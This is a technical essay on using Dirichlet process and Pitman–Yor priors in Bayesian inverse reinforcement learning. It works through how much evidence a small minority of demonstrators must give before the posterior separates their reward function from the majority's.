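# Detecting small groups of demonstrators with Dirichlet process and Pitman–Yor priors

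## What is a Dirichlet process mixture of demonstrators, and what counts as finding a small group?

A Dirichlet process mixture is a statistical model for sorting observations into groups when the number of groups is unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function (roughly, the preferences) behind observed behaviour. Researchers combine the two because people in a crowd seldom share one reward function, and researchers usually want to learn how many different ones there are. Small groups are hard to detect. If five people out of a hundred act on a different reward function, the model can give them their own group or leave them in the large group and treat their behaviour as noise.

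### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

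Behaviour rarely settles the matter. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw a decision process with four states in which at least three reward functions, each with its high value on a different state, make sense of the same policy. They conclude that the learner needs a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single answer. It begins with a prior and updates it on each action it observes. For the update it needs the probability of an action given a reward, and they take this to be

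P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; R)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the person in state s. Q(s, a; R) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β is a rationality parameter: at β = 0 the person picks at random, and at large β the person almost always picks the best action. People who choose by this rule are Boltzmann-rational. If the left-hand route is worth 1 more than the right-hand one and β is 2, such a person goes left 88% of the time. The model treats successive choices as independent given the state and the reward, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and the logarithms add up.

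The rule allows for mistakes, which makes a small group harder to detect. It gives someone who prefers left a 12% probability of turning right. So a few people who turn right deliberately do not contradict the hypothesis that everyone prefers left. They only make it less probable, by an amount that depends on how often they turn right.

### What happens when one reward has to fit everybody

Suppose that 95 of n = 100 demonstrators share one reward type and the other m = 5 hold another, so the minority's share is ε = 0.05. Each person supplies J demonstrations. For now, each demonstration is a single choice between the two routes, left is worth 1 more than right to each of the 95 and 1 less to each of the 5, and β is 2 for everyone. The 95 then go left 88% of the time and the 5 go left 12%, so about 84% of the recorded choices are left turns.

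A learner that fits a single reward to all the demonstrations needs a value gap of 0.84 to reproduce this 84%. None of the hundred demonstrators has that gap. The fit represents the minority's opposite preference as a slightly weaker preference shared by everyone. If the population had split evenly, the fitted gap would have been zero, which implies indifference, even though none of the demonstrators was indifferent.

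Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, call the result of such pooling "an average that represents nobody". Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, hold that a single reward cannot accurately explain trajectories that came from different rewards. The maximum-entropy method, the common alternative to the Bayesian one, averages explicitly. It looks for a reward under which the expected count of each feature (coins collected, collisions, time in the left lane) equals the average count over all the demonstrations. If the demonstrators belong to different groups, that average is a blend of the groups, weighted by how much data each contributed.

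Before the Dirichlet process was applied to this problem, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) estimated a separate reward for each trajectory, with only a prior shared between them. This makes little use of the similarities between people, and one person's data may be too limited to determine their reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2011) instead grouped trajectories into clusters and fitted one reward to each cluster, but the user had to specify the number of clusters. That is a problem when a minority may have gone unnoticed, because the user doesn't know how many groups there are.

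### The Dirichlet process and its seating rule

The mixture model describes how the data might have come about, in three lines:

G ~ DP(α, G₀)

wᵢ ~ G, for each demonstrator i

demonstrations of i ~ the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with reward wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the vector of reward parameters that demonstrator i acts on. The base distribution G₀ is the prior over such vectors, and a common choice is an independent normal distribution for each entry. G is a random distribution over rewards, drawn from the Dirichlet process DP(α, G₀). This means that if the space of possible rewards is divided into any finite number of regions X₁, …, X_r, the probabilities that G gives to those regions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG₀(X₁), …, αG₀(X_r). The average of G is G₀, and G varies less around G₀ when the concentration parameter α is larger.

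The process is useful for grouping people because this definition makes G discrete even when G₀ is smooth, as Arora and colleagues explain, so repeated draws from G can land on exactly the same value. Demonstrators whose draws coincide have the same reward function and form a cluster. Before seeing any data, the probability that any two demonstrators share a cluster is 1/(α + 1), or one half at α = 1 (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022, *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*).

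One can work with the clusters directly and leave G out altogether. The Chinese restaurant process does this by imagining the demonstrators as customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table. When i − 1 people have already sat down, the next one

- joins table j, where n_j people sit, with probability n_j / (i − 1 + α);
- opens a new table with probability α / (i − 1 + α).

Each table is a cluster, and everyone at it shares one reward, drawn from the base distribution G₀ when the table is opened. (*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes this as painting the table with a colour from G₀.) Large tables grow faster than small ones. A new table is always possible, but with α = 1 the hundredth customer opens one with a probability of only 1/100.

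Multiplying these probabilities together gives the prior probability of a whole partition, that is, of one particular division of the n demonstrators into k clusters of sizes n₁, …, n_k. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012), in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, collect the factors. Each of the k openings contributes an α. The second person at a table contributes a 1, the third a 2, and so on up to n_j − 1, which makes (n_j − 1)! for the table. Each arrival also contributes a denominator, α plus the number of people already seated. The result is

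P(partition) = α^k ∏(n_j − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)].

With three people and α = 1, the formula gives probability 1/3 to the partition with everyone together, 1/6 to each of the three partitions that set one person apart, and 1/6 to the partition with everyone alone. The probability of a partition depends only on the sizes of its clusters, not on the order of arrival, so we can use the restaurant story without assuming that some demonstrators really came first.

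The posterior probability of a partition is proportional to its prior probability times a second factor, which depends on the data. This factor is the product of one term per cluster. Each term is the likelihood of all the cluster's demonstrations under a single shared reward, averaged over the base distribution. Giving the five unusual people their own cluster lets them have a reward that suits them, which raises the second factor. But it also splits a large cluster, which lowers the prior probability at ordinary values of α. Whether the five come out as a group depends on which change is bigger.

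The Pitman–Yor process adds one parameter to the seating rule, a discount σ, and writes θ for the concentration. With k tables open, a newcomer joins table j with probability proportional to n_j − σ and opens a new one with probability proportional to θ + kσ. *Hierarchical Species Sampling Models* (2018) traces the family to Pitman (1995) and Pitman and Yor (1997) and gives its usual range, 0 ≤ σ < 1 and θ > −σ. Every occupied table thus gives up σ of its weight to the prospect of a new one, and the number of tables grows faster as people arrive. At σ = 0 the rule is the Dirichlet process again. Whether the discount does anything for a group of five is a separate matter, since it takes the same σ from small tables as from large ones. (Notation varies here: *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) states the same rule with α for the discount.)

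### How the prior came to reward learning

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined these pieces. They used Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood and placed a Dirichlet process over the rewards, with a normal prior on each reward entry as the base distribution. Their algorithm samples from the posterior by going through the trajectories repeatedly. For each trajectory, it proposes a cluster by the seating rule and, if the cluster is new, draws a reward for it from the base distribution. It then computes the ratio of the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward to its likelihood under the current one, and accepts the move with probability equal to that ratio, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. A separate step adjusts the reward of each cluster.

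A sampler that uses this procedure can run for some time without finding a small group, even when the partition that separates the group has most of the posterior probability. If it starts with the hundred demonstrators in one cluster and α = 1, it proposes a new cluster for each person about once every hundred passes, and so for some member of the minority about once every twenty. The new cluster's reward is drawn without regard to that person's demonstrations, so it may fit them no better than the majority's reward does.

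Choi and Kim's most informative test used the video game *Mario Bros.* Four players with different styles supplied three trajectories each: an expert who collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector who avoided killing, an enemy killer who avoided coins, and a "speedy Gonzales" who avoided both. The algorithm returned five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories in the expert's cluster, which Choi and Kim count as the only mistake. But their table of assignments also shows one of the enemy killer's trajectories alone in a fifth cluster, although its reward was similar to that of the enemy killer's other two. So even with only twelve trajectories, the test produced one surplus cluster and one case of absorption (the posterior assigns a unit to another group's cluster although its true reward differs).

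We can't learn from the test how minorities fare, because it included none. Every reward type supplied the same amount of training data in all three of Choi and Kim's test problems, and Katupilla and Lakshminath likewise gave each of their types ten trajectories. Choi and Kim also cluster trajectories rather than people. They assume no knowledge of who produced which trajectory, so trajectories from the same coin collector could end up in two clusters. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the same period, partitions the observations into even smaller groups, each with a simpler reward.

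When the records identify who gave each demonstration, the learner can give each person one label and multiply the likelihoods of that person's J demonstrations before comparing clusters. The formulas stay the same, with demonstrators in place of trajectories. Ten demonstrations can set a person apart even when one would be ambiguous. Each of the hundred demonstrators is labeled this way.

Later work has mostly changed the reward model and kept the seating rule, under which an existing cluster gains members in proportion to its size. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) combines the rule with maximum-entropy learning, partly to handle data aggregated from many users. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) keeps the rule and replaces the linear reward with a neural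 network.

### Three senses in which a learner can find the five

Saying that such a model has found the minority among the hundred demonstrators could mean that the posterior gives high probability to more than one reward type, that the right five people are in a cluster of their own, or that the learner has recovered the reward those five act on. The published results show that one of these can be true without another.

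The weakest of these claims is that more than one type exists, and a Dirichlet process makes it very likely in advance. With α = 1, the partition formula gives a probability of 99!/100!, or 1/100, that 100 demonstrators all fall in a single cluster. The prior probability of more than one cluster is therefore 99%. A posterior of 99% would add no evidence for a second type, and the extra clusters could contain any of the demonstrators.

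Checking whether the learner has found the right people requires looking at the partition, but a hundred people can be divided into clusters in more than 10¹¹⁵ ways, too many to list. Two summaries are common. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) partition is the one with the highest posterior probability. The co-clustering probability of two demonstrators is the posterior probability that they share a cluster, which the learner can estimate as the fraction of its samples in which they do. Before the data arrive, this probability is 1/(α + 1) for every pair. Among the hundred demonstrators, 10 pairs are within the minority and 475 pairs join a minority member to a majority member. If the learner has found the group, the co-clustering probability should be near one for each of the 10 pairs and near zero for each of the 475.

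The two summaries can disagree. If the posterior gives 60% to the partition with everyone together and 40% to the one with the five set apart, the MAP partition is a single cluster, and anyone who reads only that will conclude that there is no minority. The co-clustering probabilities are 1 for every pair within either group and 0.6 for every pair across them, so the five are still visible as a block. A 40% probability that they are separate may or may not be enough to act on.

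Overall agreement scores are a poor guide when one group is this small. A learner that merges everybody still classifies 4,475 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 90%. Many authors therefore report the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance. It is 1 for a perfect grouping, about 0 for a random one, and exactly 0 for a single cluster when there are really several groups.

Katupilla and Lakshminath's experiments illustrate how far the accuracy of the cluster count can diverge from the accuracy of the assignments. They simulated agents on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured objects. With three reward types, they report the correct number of clusters in all runs, but an adjusted Rand index of only 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. There is some doubt about the count, because they also say that on the second grid the sampler reached three clusters only temporarily. When they tested different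 values of α, apparently on data with two true types and with a shorter run, the index was higher with four clusters (0.667) than with three (0.458). The study is small and has few runs, so the exact figures are not reliable. But the assignments were more accurate when the count was further from the truth, which is enough to rule out using the accuracy of the count as a measure of the accuracy of the assignments.

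Grouping trajectories correctly does not guarantee recovering the rewards behind them. On their two-type problem, Katupilla and Lakshminath obtained a perfect grouping, with an index of 1.000. They also scaled the reward vectors to length one and measured the distance between each true vector and the nearest recovered one. The average was 1.355, and two such vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart. So if the measure is as they define it, the learner sorted every trajectory correctly but recovered rewards that were, on average, nearly at right angles to the true ones. The paper nevertheless describes the relevant weights as accurately recovered. The ambiguity that Ramachandran and Amir described may partly explain the mismatch, because the default grid contained no blue objects, and no behaviour on such a grid can reveal how much an agent likes blue.

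A learner can also do fairly well on rewards without finding any groups. Choi and Kim measured how much value an agent would lose, under its true reward, by following the policy optimal for the learned reward. In a simulated highway problem with three driving styles, the average loss was 0.35 or 0.36 with the Dirichlet process, depending on the reward prior, and 0.52 when the learner treated each trajectory separately. The method with a fixed number of clusters had an average loss of 4.53 even when given the correct number, because it often settled on a bad grouping and then fitted rewards to the wrong mixtures of drivers.

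A loss of this kind is also the natural test for the five demonstrators, provided we compute it for them separately. If absorption causes a loss of 10 units for each of the five and none for the other 95, the average loss over all hundred is 0.5.

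## How much evidence must a small group supply to be split from the majority?

With α = 1, the partition that separates the five demonstrators has a far lower prior probability than the partition that keeps all hundred together. The five will be split off only if their behaviour provides enough evidence to outweigh that difference.

### The prior odds against a separate cluster

The split odds are the prior probability of the partition that gives the minority its own cluster, divided by the prior probability of the partition that merges it with the majority. Both follow from the partition formula. With one cluster of n people the numerator is α(n − 1)!, and with clusters of m and n − m people it is α²(m − 1)!(n − m − 1)!. The denominators cancel, which leaves

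split odds = α (m − 1)! (n − m − 1)! / (n − 1)!.

For 5 people out of 100 and α = 1, this comes to 24/(99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95), or about 1 in 358 million. Evidence can be measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, where each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The demonstrations must provide more than 19.7 nats of evidence for a separate cluster, or 3.9 for each of the five, to make it more probable than the merged partition.

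Moving the five out of the large cluster one at a time gives the same total. Under the seating rule, the first leaves a table with 99 other people for an empty table with weight α = 1. The second leaves 98 others to join one person, the third leaves 97 to join two, and so on.

| Person moved | Cluster sizes afterwards | Prior odds against the move | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 and 1 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
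| Second | 98 and 2 | 98 to 1 | 4.58 |
| Third | 97 and 3 | 97 to 2 | 3.88 |
| Fourth | 96 and 4 | 96 to 3 | 3.47 |
| Fifth | 95 and 5 | 95 to 4 | 3.17 |

The first two moves make up almost half of the total. This matters for samplers that reassign one person at a time. Suppose each of the five supplies 4.2 nats of evidence, ignoring for now the penalty for fitting another reward. The full split is then 1.3 nats better than merging. But the partitions with only one, two or three of the five set apart are all worse than merging, and the sampler has to pass through them to reach the full split.

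A simple approximation shows what the cost depends on. The ratio (n − 1)!/(n − m − 1)! is a product of m numbers that are all close to n when the minority is small, so its logarithm is about m log n. Stirling's formula gives about m log m − m for the logarithm of (m − 1)!. Subtracting one from the other, and writing ε for m/n, gives

cost ≈ m [log(1/ε) + 1] − log α.

Each member of the minority therefore costs about log(1/ε) + 1 nats. At ε = 0.05 that is 4.0, close to the exact 3.9. The concentration parameter enters only once, however many people are in the group, because the split adds only one cluster. (What other values of α do is a question for a later section.)

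The minority's share therefore matters far more than its size. With 50 people out of 1,000, the total evidence required rises to about 200 nats, but there are also ten times as many people to supply it, so each must still supply 4.0. With 5 people out of 1,000, the requirement is 31.3 nats, or 6.3 per person, and with 5 out of a million it is 65.9 nats, or 13.2 per person. So a group of fixed size becomes harder to separate as the majority grows, even though its members behave exactly as before.

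Most of the 19.7 nats are needed to specify which five of the hundred people form the group. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose them, and the natural logarithm of that number is 18.1. Only the other 1.6 nats reflect how improbable the Dirichlet process makes a group of five at all, so its tendency to favor large tables explains little of the total.

*A score function for Bayesian cluster analysis* (Noble and Rajkowski, 2019) proves a general version of this for any prior that first draws a weight for each type and then assigns people to types at random according to those weights. The Dirichlet process can be constructed this way. If the cluster shares stay fixed while n grows, the logarithm of a partition's prior probability, divided by n, tends to minus the entropy of the shares. For two clusters the entropy is ε log(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.199 nats per demonstrator at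 ε = 0.05. One demonstrator in twenty belongs to the minority, so this is 3.97 nats per minority member. The proof requires the prior to allow weights close to the actual shares, but it uses no other property of the Dirichlet process.

### The cost of fitting another reward

The other factor in the posterior, the average likelihood of the demonstrations, also includes a penalty for splitting. The average covers every reward that the base distribution allows for the new cluster, and most of these fit the five demonstrations badly. A wider base distribution lowers the average.

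To see how large this cost is, suppose that each demonstrator's record boils down to a single number, such as an estimate of how much that person values the left-hand route. Within a group these numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the base distribution for the group's true value is uniform over a range of width W. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture*, work out how the average likelihoods of the two partitions compare in this case. Writing D for the difference between the two groups' averages, the average likelihood of the split partition divided by that of the merged one is

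(√(2π) / W) · √( n / (m(n − m)) ) · exp( m(n − m) D² / (2n) ),

apart from a correction that is within 1% of one when all the numbers lie at least three standard deviations inside the range. The exponential is the evidence for the split. The factors in front of it are the cost of the second reward. Yang and colleagues state their lemma only as a lower bound, with the exponential replaced by 1, because their subject was how readily these models open surplus clusters. The full expression appears in the proof.

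For 5 people out of 100 and a range of W = 10, the penalty for the second reward is 2.2 nats. Adding the 19.7 nats for the partition brings the evidence required to 21.9 nats. The exponent, 2.375 D², reaches that total when D is 3.03, which makes the two partitions equally probable. The minority's average must therefore lie about three within-group standard deviations from the majority's.

That is a demanding requirement, but the groups still overlap at this distance. About six of the 95 majority members would fall on the minority's side of the midpoint, more than the minority's total membership.

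The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes, with α = 1 and W = 10 throughout.

| Minority | Cost of the partition (nats) | Per member | Cost of the second reward | Break-even distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 of 100 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 50 of 100 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 of 1,000 | 31.3 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 199.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

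An even split requires the most evidence in total and the least per member. The required distance, D, varies less than these amounts do, because the evidence grows with the square of D.

These distances translate into evidence per demonstrator, meaning the expected log-likelihood advantage of a minority member's own type over the majority type. In this model it is D²/2, or 4.6 nats at the break-even distance for 5 of 100. That is slightly more than a fifth of 21.9, because the merged cluster doesn't have to use the majority's reward. It uses a compromise that lies 5% of the way towards the minority, and this recovers some of the lost fit. (Further demonstrations from the same person make the estimate more precise, so the same gap in reward spans more standard deviations. How many demonstrations that takes is the next question.)

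Widening the base distribution makes little difference. Raising W from 10 to 100 adds 2.3 nats to the penalty for a second reward but increases the break-even distance only from 3.03 to 3.19. The number of reward parameters matters more. If a reward has ten weights, each estimated with the same precision and with a range of 10, the penalty for a second reward is 21.6 nats, which is larger than the penalty for the partition. The two groups must then be 4.2 standard deviations apart, measured across all ten weights together. So a learner whose reward model has many weights needs more evidence to separate the same five people, unless the extra weights capture differences that a simpler model would miss.

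### What a larger population changes

Rajkowski (2018), in *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture*, studied which partitions have the highest posterior probability when the number of observations is very large. His model has normal clusters with a known within-cluster variance and a normal base distribution for their averages. For a single measurement per person, his criterion gives each partition the score

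between-cluster variance / (2 × within-cluster variance) − entropy of the cluster shares.

The between-cluster variance is the variance of the cluster averages, weighted by cluster size. The score is in nats per person, up to a constant shared by all partitions. If one way of dividing the range of possible observations scores higher than another, the corresponding partition of the data has the higher posterior probability once n is large enough.

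Neither α nor the spread of the base distribution appears in the criterion, which Rajkowski calls somewhat surprising. They drop out because, as worked out above, each cluster contributes one factor of α and one penalty for its reward, and that penalty grows only with the logarithm of the cluster's size. The evidence and the entropy grow in proportion to n, so they eventually outweigh both.

For a partition that matches the true types, the criterion favours the split when ε(1 − ε)D²/2 exceeds the entropy. The required distance D is 2.4 standard deviations for two equal groups, 2.9 for a minority of 5%, 3.4 for 1% and 4.0 for 0.1%. With only a hundred people, the figure for 5% was already 3.0, so observing more people does very little to make the correct partition more probable than the merged one. That requires more evidence from each person.

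In Rajkowski's example, two large groups fail this test. Half of the population follows a normal distribution centred on −1.01 and half follows one centred on +1.01, both with variance 1, and the model's parameters match. The density barely has two peaks. Splitting people by the sign of their values gives a score of −0.0046, while keeping everyone together gives 0, so with enough data the single cluster is more probable than the split.

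Dividing people by their true type scores even worse, at −0.18. The entropy is the same, but the true averages are only 2.02 apart. The averages of the positive and negative numbers are 2.35 apart, because sorting people by their measurements exaggerates the difference between the groups.

Rajkowski compares only these two partitions, and the single cluster is not the best partition overall. By the same formula, putting everyone above 3 in a separate cluster scores about 0.004 higher than merging. That cluster contains 1.2% of the population. Nearly all of its members belong to the right-hand group, but it leaves out most of that group.

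Something similar happens to small groups. When a minority makes up 5% of the population and its average is 2.5 above the majority's, giving the true minority its own cluster scores 0.05 nats per person lower than merging the two groups. But a cluster of everyone beyond the minority's average scores 0.014 nats per person higher than merging. In a population of 1,000, this cluster would hold about 31 people, made up of half of the minority's 50 members and six people from the majority. In a population of 100, the same split gains 1.4 nats, which is less than the penalty for adding a second reward.

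The most probable (MAP) partition may therefore absorb only part of a minority and separate the members whose records happen to look most extreme. Rajkowski proves that, in his model, the clusters of the MAP partition occupy ranges that share at most one data point, so the partition can't match the true grouping where two types overlap.

He also proves that, if the average squared size of the observations stays bounded, every MAP cluster that reaches into a fixed region eventually holds at least a fixed fraction of all the observations. A group that stays at five people while the population grows without limit therefore eventually loses its separate cluster. This agrees with the evidence required per member, which rises with log n for a group of fixed size.

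All of this assumes that the learner knows how much people vary within a group. If it assumes too little variation, it will find groups that don't exist. Rajkowski considers a single population spread evenly between −1 and 1. With an assumed within-cluster standard deviation of 0.1, the best partition has five or six arbitrary clusters. In reward learning, the rationality parameter β similarly sets how much unusual behaviour the model can attribute to chance.

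Learning the variance from the data makes small groups harder to separate. Noble and Rajkowski derive a criterion for clusters whose variances are unknown. Under it, a 5% minority with the same true variance as the majority must be 3.2 standard deviations away before the correct partition scores better than merging the two groups, compared with 2.9 when the variance is known. For two equal groups, the required distance rises from 2.4 to 3.5, because a single wide cluster describes both fairly well.

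Rajkowski's proof that the MAP partition converges to the best-scoring one covers only data confined to a bounded range, which excludes normal data. Comparisons between fixed partitions, like the one in his ±1.01 example, don't need that restriction. He also treats only the Gaussian model and doubts that his proofs will carry over to others, because they depend on its exact formula. Noble and Rajkowski's general result implies that the entropy term still applies to Boltzmann-rational choices, but the distances in standard deviations are only a guide.

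### When the types are already known

Much of the cost comes from having to discover the group. Suppose that an earlier study has already established both reward types and their shares, and that the learner only has to decide which type a new person belongs to. Before any demonstrations, the odds against the minority type are (1 − ε)/ε. The person's behaviour must therefore supply

log((1 − ε)/ε) nats,

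which is 2.9 at ε = 0.05. In the Gaussian model a typical member of the minority supplies that much at a distance of 2.4 standard deviations, against 3.0 for having the group of five recognised in the first place.

The Dirichlet process gives the same figure once the group exists. If 95 people sit at one table and 5 at another, the odds are 95 to 5 that the next person joins the larger table rather than the smaller.

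Five people at 2.9 nats each would need 14.7 nats in all, about five fewer than the 19.7 nats for the partition. The difference arises because known shares make the merged partition improbable. If 5% of people hold the minority type, the chance that none of a hundred people does is 0.6%, which counts against merging by 5.1 nats. A learner that doesn't know of a second type can't count its absence against merging, which is why log(1/ε) + 1 includes an extra nat per member. Discovering the group also requires fitting its reward, which adds 2.2 nats in the example unless the reward is already known.

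### Why the posterior can be sure of a type that its best partition omits

Ascolani and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict the need for a minimum distance between types. If the data come from t types with fixed shares, then under fairly mild conditions the posterior probability of fewer than t clusters goes to zero as n grows. The result requires no minimum distance between the types, and its conditions cover the normal distribution. The posterior probability of a single cluster must therefore vanish in Rajkowski's example, even though the single cluster is more probable than either the division by sign or the division by true type.

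Both results can hold because Rajkowski compares individual partitions, whereas the number of clusters depends on the total probability of all the partitions with that number. When Yang and colleagues add up all the ways of splitting a cluster, the number of ways to choose m people almost cancels the factorials in the split odds, leaving αn/(m(n − m)). For a group of 5 among 100 people and α = 1, this is 0.21, so the prior penalty for having some group of five, whoever they are, is only 1.6 nats. The other 18.1 nats apply only to a claim about who the five are.

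The proof by Ascolani and colleagues reflects this, since it never identifies a partition. It shows that the posterior concentrates on populations whose overall distribution of behaviour is close to the true one, and that a mixture of too few types can't come close enough. One slightly loose step treats a model with fewer than t occupied clusters as a mixture of fewer than t types, although a Dirichlet process always reserves some weight for types not yet seen. That weight averages α/(α + n), which vanishes as n grows, so the gap in the proof looks repairable.

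The most probable partition can merge everyone even while the evidence for a second type keeps growing. This happens with the two routes from the previous section if each person chooses twice and the base distribution allows no value gap larger than 1 in either direction. As before, β is 2, majority members go left 88% of the time, and the 5% in the minority go right 88% of the time. About 5.2% of people then turn right twice. If everyone shared one reward, with the fitted gap of 0.84, only 2.5% would. Two types therefore fit better than one by 0.018 nats per person, or about 18 nats for 1,000 people, which makes a second type all but certain.

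But no single partition benefits from this. The best alternative to merging puts everyone who turned right twice in their own cluster, and it scores 0.009 nats per person below merging. The partition that matches the true types scores 0.059 below. With 1,000 people, these gaps are about 9 and 59 nats. A learner that reports only the MAP partition will therefore report one cluster, even though the data leave almost no doubt that there are two types.

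The rest of the posterior is more informative than the MAP partition. Two right turns supply 4 nats in favour of the minority type, more than the 2.9 required when types and shares are known. Once there are enough people to estimate both rewards accurately, someone who turned right twice has a 74% probability of belonging to the minority. Their co-clustering probability with someone who turned left twice is about 0.26. So the learner can know that a minority exists, roughly how large it is, what it wants and who its likely members are, even though the MAP partition does not separate them from the majority.

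A reward learner can fail to meet the proposition's conditions. The proposition holds for fixed shares, so it does not cover a group that stays at five people while the population grows. It also gives no rate. With 100 people instead of 1,000, the evidence for a second type in this example would be less than 2 nats. One condition requires the likelihood to spread out or drift away as the parameters grow without limit, which suits measurements but fails for a choice between two routes. Bounding the rewards, as in the example, avoids this problem.

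Another condition is that no smaller number of types can produce exactly the same distribution of behaviour. This condition fails when each person chooses only once between two routes. A single reward with a gap of 0.84 then reproduces the 84% of left turns exactly, so adding more demonstrators cannot show that some of them wanted to go right.

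## How many demonstrations supply that evidence?

To make a separate cluster as probable as the merged one, each of the five minority members has to supply about 3.9 nats of evidence, plus a share of the penalty for a second reward. A single choice can supply more than a nat or almost none, depending on how differently the two types act in the situations the learner observes.

### The evidence in a single choice

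Suppose that someone takes action a, which the minority type would take with probability p(a) and the majority type with probability q(a). The action supplies log(p(a)/q(a)) nats of evidence that the person belongs to the minority. This figure is negative if majority members take that action more often, so some of a minority member's choices will count against the correct answer. The average over the choices that a minority member might make is

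KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the available actions. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. It is zero when the two types choose with identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

A demonstration usually passes through several states. Which state comes next depends partly on the environment, but the environment's probabilities are the same for both types, so they cancel out of the ratio and only the choices count. If a minority member visits state s an average of N(s) times per demonstration, then J demonstrations supply

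evidence per demonstrator = J × Σ N(s) KL(p_s ‖ q_s),

where the sum runs over states, and p_s and q_s are the two types' action probabilities in state s.

If minority members in the two-route example turn right 80% of the time and majority members 20%, each right turn adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, of evidence, and each left turn subtracts the same amount. A minority member's choices then supply 0.83 nats each on average, so about five choices are enough to reach 3.9 nats. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, a right turn adds only 0.41 nats, and left turns cancel most of that. The average falls to 0.08 nats per choice, and reaching 3.9 takes 49 choices. The difference between the two probabilities is a third as large as before, but the average evidence per choice is only about a tenth as large.

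The second reward adds a further penalty. We can include it by assuming that the base distribution is uniform over the probability of turning right. The average likelihood of a cluster with R right turns and L left turns is then R! L! / (R + L + 1)!, so we can compare the split and merged partitions directly. The table compares them for 5 people out of 100 with α = 1, assuming that each group turns right exactly as often as expected. The β column shows the rationality parameter that produces these choices when the preferred route is worth 1 more than the other.

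| Right turns, minority and majority | β | Nats per choice | Choices each to cover the partition | Choices each with the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% and 20% | 1.39 | 0.83 | 5 | 6 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 12 | 14 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.41 | 0.081 | 49 | 58 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.20 | 0.020 | 197 | 242 |

The last column also accounts for the merged cluster's compromise reward, which fits the minority slightly better than the majority's reward does. At 80% and 20%, with six choices per demonstrator, the data favour separate rewards by 23.3 nats. Subtracting 1.7 nats for the second reward leaves 21.6, which exceeds the 19.7 needed for the partition. With five choices per demonstrator, 17.8 nats remain, which is just short of that threshold.

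The penalty for the second reward grows with half the logarithm of the number of choices, so it is only 2.6 nats even at 58 choices each. If the reward had ten weights and each carried the same penalty, about eleven choices would be needed instead of six.

### Identifying the right five people

At these break-even points, the correct partition is only as probable as the merged one, and many other partitions share the remaining probability. If each demonstrator makes five choices at the 80% and 20% rates, on average about 5.5 of the 95 majority members will turn right at least three times by chance, which is more than the number of people in the real minority.

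Even a learner that knew both types and their shares would make mistakes. It would need log(95/5), or 2.9 nats, of evidence to assign someone to the minority, which means at least three more right turns than left turns. With five choices each, it would misassign about two of the hundred people on average. The average falls to 0.4 with 11 choices and 0.04 with 21. It takes about six choices each to make the correct split competitive with merging, and about twenty to be fairly sure who belongs to the minority.

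The required number of demonstrations also rises with the size of the population, because each additional person is another opportunity for error. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* for a simpler kind of data, in which each trajectory moves between states at random and nobody chooses an action. Their measure of difficulty has the same form as the evidence formula above. It is the divergence between two types' behaviour in each state, weighted by how often a trajectory visits that state. The length of each trajectory times this divergence must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trajectories if the number of misplaced trajectories is to stay bounded as the population grows. The logarithm of a million is three times that of a hundred, so sorting a million people with only a few errors takes roughly three times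 as much evidence from each person as sorting a hundred.

Their bound is much less informative for small samples. It depends on the share of the smallest cluster divided by the error rate, and its constants are loose. For 5 trajectories out of 100, with at most one error and 95% confidence, it requires less than 0.04 nats per trajectory, which is too little for any method to succeed.

### More choices or more people?

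The prior penalty for a partition depends only on the cluster sizes. For a group of 5 people out of 100, it is 19.7 nats however many choices each person makes. The evidence for separate rewards is proportional to J, the number of choices per person. If the two groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, ten choices per person supply about 39 nats in total, comfortably more than the combined penalty for the partition and the second reward.

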